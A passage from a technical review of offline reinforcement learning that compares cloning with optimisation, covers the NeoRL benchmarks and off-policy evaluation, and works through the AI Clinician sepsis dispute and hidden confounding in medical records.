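NEUBAY still uses uncertainty to decide when to end a simulated run. It stops when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. When Ni and colleagues shortened the runs by lowering this limit, the average locomotion score fell to 22.5 and the value estimates became far too high. Long runs help because the value estimate then consists mostly of predicted rewards and depends less on a guess about the rewards after the run ends. Dropping the penalty therefore brought back overestimation, and NEUBAY needed long runs to reduce it. Ni and colleagues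 also tuned two settings for each dataset by running policies in the true environment, which a hospital cannot do.

### When optimising beats copying

The most cautious use of a dataset is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions and ignores the rewards. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) identifies conditions under which offline reinforcement learning does better, even when the records come from experts.

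They assume that the total reward of a run never exceeds 1, as in tasks that end in success or failure. Write H for the effective horizon, |S| for the number of states, N for the number of rows and C for the concentrability coefficient of the best policy. Up to constants and logarithms, the loss relative to the best policy is at most

(C − 1)H/2 + |S|H/N for cloning, and

√(C|S|H/N) + C|S|H/N for a pessimistic learner.

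Suppose |S| = 100, H = 100 and N = 1,000,000. With perfect expert data, C = 1 and the bounds are 0.01 for cloning and 0.11 for the pessimistic learner. If C rises to 1.01, the bound for cloning rises to 0.51, while the bound for the pessimistic learner stays at about 0.11. A small departure from expert behaviour in the data can make a cloned policy much worse, because the policy repeats the departure over a long horizon.

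Kumar and colleagues prove that no method can improve on cloning without further assumptions when C is exactly 1. But C can exceed 1 even if the expert always acts optimally, for example if the policy starts from different states after deployment.

Optimising can also help when few states are critical, meaning that only a few actions work there. A narrow doorway is critical for a robot, but in a wide corridor it can move in many directions and still reach the exit. An offline learner can use rewards to find which actions are good enough in the corridor, while cloning trains a policy to copy every detail of the behaviour. Kumar and colleagues prove that an offline learner can at least match cloning if runs contain about one critical state on average. The proof requires a minimum number of rows for every state-action pair, so it doesn't apply where coverage is low.

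Their third result concerns noisy expert data, which show what happens after small mistakes. If these data cover the states and actions that the best policy often uses, the bound on the learner's loss grows with √H, whereas the bound for cloning the same amount of clean expert data grows with H. However, at the level of coverage used in that comparison, the learner's bound is greater than 1, the largest possible return, so it describes how the guarantee scales but gives little information about the actual loss.

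The horizon is also a weaker argument against cloning than the factor of H in |S|H/N suggests. N rows make up about N/H runs of length H, so |S|H/N is roughly the number of states divided by the number of runs. For a given number of runs and candidate policies, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives a guarantee for cloning a deterministic expert that does not depend on the horizon. The remaining advantage of optimising comes from imperfect data and from the information in the rewards.

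Kumar and colleagues tested the argument with CQL. The table shows success rates on three simulated robot tasks, with equal amounts of expert and noisy data.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL untuned, expert data | CQL tuned, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |
| Close, open and grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
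| Open and grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |

The noisy data made much more difference than the choice of algorithm. On the 11 expert datasets in the comparison, which also included mazes and a robotic hand, untuned CQL beat cloning on only one, while tuned CQL beat it on eight. Some of the differences were small, and each result averages just three training runs. The tuning used only the recorded data, but CQL's advantage depended on doing it well.

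These results support using rewards rather than merely copying actions, but they aren't evidence for dropping pessimism, since both CQL and the learner the bounds apply to are pessimistic.

### Broad data and good data

In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) suggest why noise helps. They let policies trained on fixed datasets continue learning in the simulator and measured how far the policies' actions were from an expert's. In many tasks, the policies improved only on the states they themselves visited, not on states like those in the dataset. The original policies had apparently learned about as much as they could about familiar states and were failing in unfamiliar ones.

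Park and colleagues then collected data from experts with different amounts of random noise in their actions. On a maze task and a pen-handling task, performance generally improved as the noise increased, even though the recorded actions were worse. They recommend choosing broad coverage over high-quality actions, especially around states a good policy would visit.

The advice is for people who can still decide how to collect data. Park and colleagues used implicit Q-learning (IQL), which estimates values only from recorded actions, and trained the policy to stay close to those actions. Their result therefore doesn't support ignoring the limits of the data either.

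NEUBAY's later results fit the claim that breadth of coverage matters, though they test it only indirectly. The method was among the best on 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage. The narrow-coverage group includes five difficult mazes, so the two groups differed in their tasks as well as their coverage.

### Good policies from wrong rewards

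If a learner succeeds by optimising, it should fail when the rewards are wrong. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true values. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms, including ATAC, CQL and IQL.

Policies trained with wrong rewards still did well on several datasets. In the Hopper task, ATAC trained this way often beat both the behaviour policy and behaviour cloning, and sometimes did better than when it was trained with the true rewards.

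Li and colleagues trace this to two causes. A pessimistic learner has what they call a survival instinct, meaning that it prefers actions that keep it in well-recorded situations for a long time. The datasets also have a helpful bias. For example, a Hopper run ends when the robot falls, so the long runs are mostly good ones. A learner that only tries to stay within the data will therefore learn not to fall.

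The effect largely disappeared in the HalfCheetah task, which lacks that bias because all runs have the same length. Policies trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better there than imitation. They also tended to do worse than policies trained on true rewards when the data came from many different behaviour policies, because there were then both good and bad ways to stay within the data. Broad data can therefore be a disadvantage if the rewards are unreliable.

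A high benchmark score is thus weak evidence of successful optimisation unless the same algorithm scores lower when trained on wrong rewards. ATAC's improvement over the behaviour policy on the HalfCheetah medium-expert data is more convincing than its Hopper scores, because training on wrong rewards did lower its score on the HalfCheetah data. Li and colleagues suggest training on wrong rewards as a routine control.

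For the cautious side, the survival instinct supports pessimism because it protects against mistakes in the rewards. That protection depends on how the data were collected. In hospital records, a short stay can mean recovery or death, so a long record doesn't necessarily indicate a good outcome.

### What it costs to keep a poor policy

SPIBB did badly with a weak behaviour policy because it kept copying poor decisions. Ni and colleagues give a simpler example with two actions. In all 100 decisions, the behaviour policy took the first action, which yields a reward half the time. A sufficiently cautious learner will always choose the first action, however good the second one is.

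Suppose the second action gives a reward either 90% or 10% of the time. A learner with 100 decisions to make could try it ten times and then continue with whichever action did better. Ignoring the small chance of drawing the wrong conclusion, this gains 40 rewards if the second action is good and loses 4 if it is bad. The experiment is worthwhile if the chance that the second action is good exceeds about 9%. A learner that must commit to one action for all 100 decisions needs that chance to exceed 50%.

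The case against caution is much stronger when a policy can change after deployment. In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that offline training should then leave the policy some chance of trying uncertain actions, because later training may struggle to recover an action that the policy has almost ruled out. They accept that some caution may still be necessary, and that it fits the safety requirements of high-stakes settings.

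For a hospital, the losses from caution can be large. If 2,000 patients a year receive a treatment with a 70% survival rate, and a neglected alternative has a 75% survival rate, keeping current practice results in 100 more deaths a year than switching. But records too thin to reveal this benefit may be just as consistent with a 65% survival rate for the alternative. If that were the true rate, switching would result in 100 more deaths a year than keeping current practice.

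Switching every patient would also leave no comparison group. A randomised trial with an 80% chance of detecting a five-point improvement needs about 1,250 patients on each treatment, which would take 15 months of admissions. If the alternative were harmful, the trial would cause about 62 extra deaths, half as many as if every patient received it over the same period.

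## Whether learned policies beat the policy in use, and whether the log can show it

Most experiments on offline learning evaluate the learned policy in a simulator and compare its return with the average return in the dataset. The problem is harder for someone with a working system and a log of its decisions. The system may already do better than the average in its log, and without a simulator, the log is the only evidence before deployment of whether a new policy is an improvement.

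### Which policy to beat

Suppose the clinic in the earlier example with 21 actions has a rule of always choosing A, but deliberately took the rare actions in 2% of decisions to collect data. The dataset then averages 0.643 per decision, while the rule earns 0.65. A learner that always recommends A beats the dataset's average by 0.007, but the clinic could get the same gain by ending the experiment.

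Random variation can do more damage over a sequence of decisions, because one bad action may spoil everything after it. *NeoRL* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2021), a set of benchmark tasks meant to resemble industrial use, gives the returns of several policies with and without noise added to about a fifth of their actions. The best of the working policies for Hopper, the one-legged robot, earns 2,294 without noise and 1,551 with it, a drop of 32%. The drop is 13% for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner whose runs do not end when it stumbles. In a simulation of stock trading, noise raised the return of one mediocre policy from 300 to 357, so the dataset's average return does not always underestimate what the policy would earn without noise.

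This also affects the safety guarantees. Safe policy improvement guarantees a return close to J(β), where β is the policy that produced the data, including its noise. On the Hopper data, a method could match J(β) exactly and still have a return a third lower than the working policy's.

The noisy average is the right comparison if the variation is part of normal practice. Qin and colleagues added noise partly to imitate human error, and an organisation can't simply make inconsistent staff consistent. But it can train a policy to imitate them, which is called behaviour cloning. If the noise is centred on the intended action, the cloned policy will tend to recover that action from many noisy examples. A learned policy should therefore also beat cloning before anyone attributes its improvement to its use of rewards.

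### NeoRL

Qin and colleagues built 51 tasks from three simulated robots, an industrial control problem, stock trading and the management of energy storage in buildings. For most tasks they trained an expert policy and used earlier versions of it, which earned about 25%, 50% and 75% as much, as the low, medium and high working policies. The datasets have 99, 999 or 9,999 trajectories, except that stock trading has none with 9,999.

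The table gives the share of the 51 tasks on which each method beat three comparison policies. The figures for the noisy policy are counted from the scores in the paper, with ties counted as losses. BCQ and PLAS restrict the learner to actions resembling the recorded ones. MOPO and MB-PPO train a policy inside a learned model of the environment. MOPO adds a penalty for uncertainty, and MB-PPO is used with or without a penalty for departing from a cloned policy.

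| Method | Beats the noisy policy | Beats the working policy | Beats cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 94% | 88% | 84% |
| MB-PPO, with penalty | 78% | 65% | 57% |
| PLAS | 73% | 61% | 55% |
| BCQ | 57% | 43% | 45% |
| MB-PPO, no penalty | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| MOPO | 22% | 24% | 25% |

BCQ beats the noisy policy on most of the tasks but the working policy on fewer than half, a drop of seven tasks. For CQL, the drop is only three. CQL is also the only method whose average rank across the tasks is significantly better than that of the working policy or of cloning.

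These are wins of any size, and two rows of the scores show how much the size varies. Both datasets have 9,999 trajectories.

| Policy | Hopper, medium | HalfCheetah, high |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3,294 | 12,284 |
| Working policy | 1,530 | 9,020 |
| Noisy policy | 1,410 | 7,836 |
| Cloning | 1,669 | 8,969 |
| CQL | 3,004 | 8,738 |
| PLAS | 2,518 | 8,164 |
| BCQ | 2,020 | 2,976 |
| MB-PPO, with penalty | 2,957 | 8,959 |
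| MB-PPO, no penalty | 1,005 | 574 |
| MOPO | 180 | 1,335 |

On Hopper, CQL nearly doubles the working policy's return. On HalfCheetah, none of the six learned policies beats the working policy, although the expert's score shows that much higher returns were possible. Three of the six do beat the average return in the data, so a paper that reported only that comparison would count three successes.

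The 2022 version of *NeoRL*, by Qin, Zhang and colleagues, has 52 tasks, datasets of roughly 100, 1,000 and 10,000 trajectories, and a partly different list of methods. Its main result is again that only CQL is significantly better than the working policy. The six offline methods fail to beat cloning in 152 of 312 comparisons. Going from 100 to 1,000 trajectories helped five of the seven methods, including cloning, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 helped only three, as one would expect if the extra data mostly repeat decisions the log already covers.

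The published version also compares its data with D4RL, whose policies varied their actions more. On the medium-quality task for Walker2d, a two-legged robot, CQL beats the dataset's average by 64 points with the D4RL data and by 14 with the NeoRL data, on a scale where the expert scores 100. For Hopper, the gains are 55 and 23. Results on D4RL may therefore be a poor guide to how well a method works on a cautious system's log.

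Newer methods have improved on CQL. Ni and colleagues list results on NeoRL's robot tasks, where CQL averages 56 and the best method, VIPO, averages 73. The policies in use would average about 48 on that scale, going by the raw scores in the 2021 paper, so VIPO's lead over them is about three times CQL's.

### NeoRL-2

*NeoRL-2* (Gao, Tu and colleagues, 2025) sets harder conditions in its seven tasks, including delayed effects, disturbances that the policy cannot control, safety limits and very small datasets. The data-collecting policies act deterministically, so they have no deliberate noise that a learned policy could remove. Most training datasets have 100,000 rows, but the one for controlling a fusion reactor has only 2,000.

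Gao and colleagues ran nine methods. TD3+BC exceeded the data's average return on six tasks, and no other method did so on more than four. No method beat that average by at least five points on more than three tasks. The *Dataset Card for NeoRL‑2*, from Polixir, the company behind the benchmark, calls TD3+BC the most reliable of the nine and the model-based methods brittle.

Two methods from 2026 do better. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, modify TD3+BC, which trains two Q networks. Before using an action to build a target, their method, TD3PA, shifts the action in the direction that raises a lower confidence bound, computed as the average of the two networks' values minus half their difference. (That is simply the smaller of the two values.)

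Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, adjust the strength of the constraint during training. Their method, ACPO, aims for a policy of the form

π(a | s) ∝ exp( Q(s, a)/α ) × β(a | s)^(λ/α),

where α is fixed. With λ = 0, the frequency of an action in the data doesn't matter as long as it occurs there, and with a very large λ the policy imitates the commonest actions. ACPO raises λ whenever the learned policy's actions become too improbable under a cloned copy of β, and lowers it otherwise.

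| Task | Data | Best of nine methods (2025) | Methods above the data | TD3PA | ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water flow through a long pipeline | 69.3 | 82.0 (TD3+BC) | 3 of 9 | 82.3 | 95.2 |
| Blood glucose in a simulated diabetic patient | 73.9 | 75.1 (cloning) | 2 of 9 | 74.4 | 94.9 |
| Landing a rocket in wind | 75.3 | 79.7 (TD3+BC) | 2 of 9 | 76.2 | 84.6 |
| Hopper on ground with random friction | 28.7 | 35.1 (MOBILE) | 8 of 9 | 34.2 | 33.7 |
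| Two masses joined by springs | 56.6 | 78.7 (EDAC) | 9 of 9 | 71.2 | 74.9 |
| Fusion reactor | 48.8 | 59.6 (RAMBO) | 7 of 9 | 55.6 | 61.8 |
| HalfCheetah with a safety limit | 73.6 | 71.2 (CQL) | 0 of 9 | 71.6 | 67.1 |

On six of the seven tasks, both new methods score higher than the policies that collected the data. TD3PA leads by less than one point on two of those tasks, but ACPO leads by at least nine points on five, so the 2025 finding that offline methods rarely improve much on these policies no longer holds. The scores come from only three training runs per task, and ACPO's vary by about 13 points on the glucose task.

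Cloning alone, which ignores the rewards, beats the data by 8.5 points on the springs task and 6.5 on the fusion task. Gains of that size on those two tasks are therefore weak evidence that a method has learned which actions are better.

Every method in the table does worse than the data on the last task. RAMBO, a model-based method, averaged −422. In this task, a run ends with a large negative score if the robot breaks the limit. The recorded policy never broke it, so a learner rewarded for speed cannot learn from the log where the limit is. A factory that runs its equipment within safe bounds will also have a log with no violations.

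The 2025 scores also benefited from simulator testing that a factory wouldn't have. Gao and colleagues ran several settings of each method in the simulator and reported the best, because they knew of no sufficiently stable way to evaluate policies offline. Zhang and colleagues use the same level of pessimism for all tasks, which is closer to real use. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) uses one setting throughout its experiments, which include two NeoRL-2 tasks, and compares its method with rivals tuned for each dataset.

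### Choosing a policy with fitted Q evaluation

Without a simulator, one could train many policies and use the log to pick the best. A common tool for this is fitted Q evaluation (FQE). It applies the fitted-Q procedure described earlier to one fixed policy π, then estimates the policy's value by averaging Q(s, π(s)) over states in the dataset. FQE doesn't need the behaviour policy's probabilities, and it avoids the huge variance of importance weighting over long sequences.

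In the 2021 paper, Qin and colleagues tested FQE on nine datasets for Walker2d. For each dataset, they had saved hundreds of policies from every algorithm at many settings and stages of training. They ran them all in the simulator, rescaled the results so that the worst policy scored 0 and the best scored 1, and compared the true ranking with FQE's. The figures below are for policies from the second half of training.

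| How to choose | Average score |
|---|---|
| One policy at random | 0.43 |
| FQE's top choice | 0.09 |
| The best of FQE's top three, after running all three | 0.26 |
| The best of FQE's top five, after running all five | 0.33 |

The rank correlation between FQE's order and the true order averaged −0.005 across the nine datasets and was negative on five of them. FQE's top choice did far worse than a random pick, although a ranking unrelated to the true order should do about as well as one. This is probably because of the optimiser's curse, since FQE's errors tend to be largest for the policies furthest from the data, and most of those policies are bad. Qin and colleagues found that FQE's values tended to explode, and had to clip them.

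The candidates included policies from MOPO and unpenalised MB-PPO, which did badly on every Walker2d dataset, so there were many bad policies to pick by mistake. Someone who trained only CQL would run less risk. Nine datasets for one robot are also a narrow test, but the published version repeats the exercise on all 52 tasks, with FQE and with weighted importance sampling, which divides the weighted returns by the sum of the weights. This table gives average ranks among ten policies and methods, where 1 is best.

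| | Chosen by live runs | Chosen by FQE | Chosen by weighted importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 2.19 | 4.35 | 4.60 |
| Critic-regularised regression | 4.00 | 4.56 | 4.42 |
| Working policy | 4.88 | 3.33 | 3.69 |
| Cloning | 5.04 | 3.33 | 3.77 |

CQL significantly outperforms the working policy, but when its settings have to be chosen from the log alone, the working policy does slightly better. The training runs produced good policies, but neither estimator could reliably identify them. Cloning is less affected because its error in predicting held-out actions indicates when to stop training.

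### Choosing the evaluator

FQE has its own settings to tune, such as network size and learning rate. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a way to choose among several candidate Q functions for one policy π, using only the log. The paper also reports that FQE often diverged on policies trained by CQL, which may explain some of the results above.

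The true Q function satisfies the equation Q(s, a) = r + γ Q(s′, π) on average, though not in each row, because the next state is partly a matter of chance. An obvious check squares the difference between the two sides and averages it, but the squares also count the chance variation, which can make a wrong function look better than the right one. The new method, called LSTD-Tournament, multiplies the difference by another function instead of squaring it. The score of candidate Q_i is

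max over k of | average of Q_k(s, a) × ( Q_i(s, a) − r − γ Q_i(s′, π) ) |,

where k runs over all the candidates, and the lowest score wins. Chance variation cancels in these averages, so the true function scores zero apart from sampling error.

In that example, patients were equally likely to go on to a good state (reward 1) or a bad one (reward 0). The true values of the three states were 0.5, 1 and 0, but the squared check ranked 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25 higher. The true values score 0 in the tournament. For the wrong values, the differences in the first state are −0.25 and +0.25, which cancel. The differences are −0.25 in the good state and +0.25 in the bad one, and these don't cancel once they are multiplied by the true values 1 and 0. The average over all rows is 0.0625 in size, so the tournament selects the true values.

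Liu and colleagues prove that the number of rows needed for an error of ε grows as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁴ for an earlier tournament method, so halving the error takes four times the data instead of sixteen. The proof assumes that one candidate is exactly right and that the data satisfy a coverage condition.

The experiments used versions of Hopper with different gravity and different amounts of noise. One version was treated as the true environment and produced 3,200 rows of data. The task was to select, from 15 candidate versions, the one that best predicted the returns of a set of policies. LSTD-Tournament performed consistently well, while methods that sometimes beat it failed badly when the true environment changed. Every method's errors grew when the true environment was not among the candidates.

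Another experiment mixed data from the policy under evaluation with data from a very different policy. Most selectors became less accurate as the share of relevant data fell. A better evaluator therefore removes one cause of FQE's failures but not the other, because no rule for comparing Q functions can supply outcomes that are missing from the log. The experiments also cover only one robot, and they measure the accuracy of estimated returns, not whether the method would pick good policies out of the hundreds that Qin and colleagues trained.

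### A favourable case: teaching software

Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*, report the opposite result from NeoRL. They used logs from teaching software to learn policies for choosing the difficulty of a student's next exercise, and estimated consistent improvements over the logged policy on all four datasets. The largest dataset has nearly three million answers from 100,000 students.

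Several features make this problem easier than controlling a robot. Each exercise counts as a separate decision with an immediate reward, so errors can't spread through later values and importance weights don't multiply. The action, which is the difficulty d, and the student's proficiency z are each a single number. The probability of a correct answer follows the Rasch model, 1/(1 + e^(d − z)), so it depends only on the difference between the two. The result of an exercise of difficulty 1.1 is therefore evidence about one of difficulty 1.2, and the logged policy only has to vary around each level.

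Girard and colleagues compare several estimators, some based on importance weights and others on a model of the students' answers, and treat agreement among them as a sign of reliability. Agreement rules out some errors, but not those the estimators share. Each student's proficiency is estimated from the whole record, including answers given after the software chose the exercise. A deployed policy would have only the earlier answers, so its estimate would be rougher. The software also didn't record the probabilities with which it chose exercises, so Girard and colleagues had to estimate them.

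The reward is also a problem. It is zero for a wrong answer and d − d_min for a right one, where d is the exercise's difficulty and d_min is the difficulty of the easiest exercise in the collection. Girard and colleagues say that this measures how well the difficulty is judged, not learning. It also makes the best policy depend on the easiest exercise. In the largest dataset, the expected reward for a student of proficiency 0 is highest at a difficulty of about −1.0, where the student would succeed 73% of the time. In another of the four datasets, where the easiest exercise is harder, the best difficulty for the same student is about 0.13, where the student would succeed 47% of the time. A log can show that a policy scores higher on this reward, but showing that students would learn more requires different evidence.

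### Effective sample size

Importance weighting comes with a simple warning sign. If the n trajectories have weights w₁, …, w_n, the effective sample size is

(w₁ + … + w_n)² / (w₁² + … + w_n²).

The effective sample size is n when all the weights are equal and 1 when only one weight is non-zero. Suppose ten patients have the weights 4, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The weights add up to 10 and their squares to 24, so the effective sample size is 10²/24, or about 4. The estimate is roughly as precise as an average over four patients treated under the new policy.

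For the earlier example in which clinicians toss a coin between two treatments, with 10,000 patients, the results are as follows.

| Candidate policy | Decisions per patient | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| First treatment 60% of the time | 10 | About 6,800 |
| First treatment 60% of the time | 100 | About 200 |
| First treatment always | 10 | About 10 |

With an effective sample of 10 and a survival rate near 50%, the standard error is about 16 percentage points. A hospital that reads "based on 10,000 patients" would therefore think the evidence for the last policy is much stronger than it is.

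Although a small effective sample size is a clear warning, a large one can be misleading. Suppose the clinic in the 21-action example considers a policy that chooses A 90% of the time and one particular rare action the other 10%. The weight is about 0.92 for a row with A and 102 for a row with the rare action. A sample of 100 held-out decisions has a 91% chance of not including the rare action. If it doesn't, all the non-zero weights are equal and the effective sample size is about 98, even though the sample has no information on a tenth of the policy's decisions. Calculating the effective sample size from the true average of the squared weights instead gives about 9.

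The average weight helps to detect this. It should be close to 1, but here it would be about 0.90 because the log has no rows for a tenth of the policy's decisions. It is less useful for long sequences, where a few very large weights can keep the average far from 1 by chance. If the working policy is fully deterministic, as in NeoRL-2, a candidate gets a weight of zero on every trajectory where it would have acted differently, and neither check can show what would have happened.

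### When a few policies can be tried live

An organisation that can't rely on its log might still be able to try a few policies. In *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021) argue that comparisons of offline methods should state how many policies the user may run before choosing one. They estimate the expected score of the best of k policies, each trained with randomly chosen settings. In tasks from robotics, finance and energy management, the preferred method changed with k, and behaviour cloning was often the better choice when k was small.

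If one has already trained n policies and sorted their scores so that v₁ is the lowest, the expected best of k random draws (with replacement) is

Σ vᵢ × [ (i/n)^k − ((i − 1)/n)^k ].

Suppose every cloned policy scores 50, while an offline method scores 90 with one setting in five and 20 with the others. The offline method's expected best score is 34 after one trial, 45 after two, 54 after three and 67 after five, so cloning is better for anyone who can try at most two policies. A table that reports only the best setting would show 90 for the offline method and 50 for cloning.

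This calculation assumes that the user must deploy one of the policies tried. Someone who can return to a working policy that scores 50 has more to gain, because a failed trial lowers the score only while it lasts. The expected score is then 58 after one trial of the offline method and about 70 after three. Each week-long trial loses 16 points on average, so three trials lose 48 and then gain about 20 a week. The gains make up for the loss in two and a half weeks, provided that the bad policies do no lasting harm. Bad policies might do lasting harm in a hospital, and the results of a short trial would also be noisy enough to make a lucky policy look like the best.

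### Gathering data while mostly running the behaviour policy

A gentler approach leaves most decisions to the behaviour policy and uses the rest to fill gaps in the log. In the 21-action example, the lower-confidence-bound rule needs 24 rows to identify an action that always yields a reward. The behaviour policy would need about 24,500 decisions to record that many rows for each rare action. If the clinic spread 5% of its decisions evenly over the twenty rare actions, it would need only 9,600. The 480 experimental decisions would lose about 168 rewards if none of the rare actions turned out to be good.

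A clinic can avoid most of that loss if it is looking only for an action that always yields a reward, because it can drop each action after its first failure. If the rare actions yield a reward 30% of the time, the clinic tries each one about 1.4 times on average, so the search takes about 29 experimental decisions and gives up about 10 rewards. This rule could discard an action that yields a reward 90% of the time, so a clinic that would be glad of such an action has to tolerate a few failures and give up more rewards.

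*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) turns the acceptable loss into a constraint. With high probability, the learner's total reward must stay above a fixed share of what the existing policy would have earned at every moment. If the clinic sets that share at 98% and plans for every experiment earning nothing, it can experiment in one decision out of 50. The 29 trials then take about 1,450 decisions, or fewer if some succeed, because each success allows more experiments.

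How much to experiment also depends on how long the policy will be in use. Sentenac and colleagues show that their cautious lower-confidence-bound rule, described earlier, suits a short deployment, while an optimistic rule suits a long one. Their algorithm moves from the cautious rule to the optimistic one as decisions accumulate, and does nearly as well as the better of the two at any time.

However much an organisation experiments, it should record the probability with which it chose each action. This takes almost no effort, and it saves later analysts from having to estimate those probabilities, as Girard and colleagues had to. Varying actions at random can reduce performance. The noisy Hopper policy lost a third of its performance this way, but it varied a fifth of its actions without regard to the risk. An organisation can limit the variation to actions it already considers acceptable,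 and to situations where a poor choice does little damage.

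## Medical records, where the behaviour policy is a clinician

A hospital can't log the probability of each clinician's decision the way a company can for its software, because clinicians' choices depend partly on things that aren't recorded in the chart, such as how ill a patient looks. Most of the methods described so far assume that the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. That assumption was central to a dispute over the best-known attempt to learn a treatment policy from hospital records.

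### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. It often causes low blood pressure, which clinicians treat with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that tighten the blood vessels). Practice varies widely. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) built a program to choose the doses.

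They developed the program on 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive-care units. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps and grouped the measurements of 48 variables into 750 states. Five dose levels for each of the two treatments gave 25 actions. The reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 if they died. The program then estimated a model from transition counts and computed the best policy for that model, as Basic RL does, but it applied a low count threshold, leaving out transitions seen fewer than five times.

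Komorowski and colleagues built 500 candidate policies from different groupings of the data and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its estimated value. On the separate test data, the median estimated value was 84.5 for this policy and 56.9 for the clinicians. On average, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the clinicians gave. Patients would have received vasopressor 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones.

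With these rewards, a value of 84.5 means that at most about 8% of patients die. Mortality in the test data was 16.4%, so the estimate implied that better dosing could prevent at least about half of the deaths. That would be remarkable for a condition where, according to the paper, attempts to develop new treatments had failed for a decade or more.

### Why withholding treatment scored well

The paper also evaluated a policy of never giving either treatment. Jeter, Josef and colleagues pointed out in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that this zero-drug policy scored higher than the clinicians in most of the 500 versions.

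For example, suppose 600 of 1,000 patients are mild cases, who receive no drugs and survive 95% of the time. The other 400 are severe cases, who all receive drugs. Of these, 60% survive, but only 30% would survive untreated. Overall survival is 81%, and withholding drugs from everyone would reduce it to 69%.

Only the 600 untreated patients have histories that match the zero-drug policy. Plain importance weighting counts the other 400 as zeros and gives an estimate of 57%, which is too low but errs on the safe side. The AI Clinician's evaluation used weighted importance sampling, which divides by the total weight. In this example, that removes the severe cases from the calculation and raises the estimate to 95%.

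A count threshold prevents this mistake if the chart records severity, because the data contain no severe cases treated without drugs. SPIBB would copy the clinicians in severe cases, and Decision Points RL would defer to them.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They agreed that the zero-drug score came from the healthiest patients, but denied that the same bias explained their own policy's score. A policy shaped by that bias would mostly recommend no treatment, they argued, whereas theirs recommended more vasopressor than clinicians gave.

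This is a good answer to the charge that the program had simply learned to withhold drugs, but a weaker defence of the score. The program learned its doses from transition counts and used importance sampling only to choose among the 500 versions, so the doses are weak evidence of which patients dominated the evaluation. The reply also reports that clinicians had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, nearly a third, they had taken it 5% of the time or less.

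A month before the critique appeared, *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) had proposed that readers of such studies ask whether the program had all the variables that influenced the clinicians, how many patients the estimate really rests on, and whether the policy will behave as intended with new patients. On the second question, it reported that evaluating one sepsis policy on 3,855 patients gave an effective sample size of only a few dozen. Several of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote the guidelines.

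Jeter and colleagues also trained their own version on 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. It recommended neither treatment for one patient during hours of low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues reasonably objected that this was a different model trained on a fraction of the data, and that a single patient proves little.

The criticism of the four-hour steps is harder to dismiss. Within one step, a patient's blood pressure can fall and then recover after a clinician gives a vasopressor. The summary of that step may show normal pressure and a vasopressor, so the program could learn to give the drug to patients who don't need it. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was coarse, and described the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

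### Hidden confounding

Gottesman and colleagues give the example of severely ill patients who receive fluids earlier than others and still do worse. Early fluids look harmful unless the analysis accounts for how ill the patients were. Severity is a confounder because it affects both the treatment and the outcome. The confounding is hidden if the chart doesn't capture severity.

Suppose 10,000 patients have identical charts, but clinicians can tell at the bedside which ones are deteriorating and usually give those patients a drug.

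| Patients | Number without drug | Survival without drug | Number with drug | Survival with drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 5,400 | 90% | 600 | 94% |
| Deteriorating | 400 | 40% | 3,600 | 55% |
| All, as recorded | 5,800 | 86.6% | 4,200 | 60.6% |

The drug helps both groups, but the records contain only the last row, where it appears very harmful. A learner would withhold the drug from everyone and predict that survival would rise from the current 75.6% to 86.6%. Survival would actually fall to 70%. Giving everyone the drug would raise it to 78.4%.

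Both actions have thousands of rows, far more than any count threshold used in practice. The recorded difference is about 30 standard errors, so a penalty for uncertainty would not change the choice. The policy would also pass a test on held-out patients, because their records have the same bias. A hundred times as many patients would make the error bars ten times narrower, but the bias would remain and the answer would still be wrong.

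Decision Points RL would also recommend withholding the drug, because that action has a high count and an above-average return. The same doubt applies to its favourable result on patients with low blood pressure.

Even copying the clinicians can harm patients. A program that reproduces their recorded behaviour would withhold the drug from 58% of these patients, chosen at random, and survival would be 73.5%, about two points lower than now. It would give the drug exactly as often as the clinicians do, but would no longer select the patients who need it most. Handing the decision back to a clinician avoids this loss, which is a strong reason to prefer deferral to imitation in medicine.

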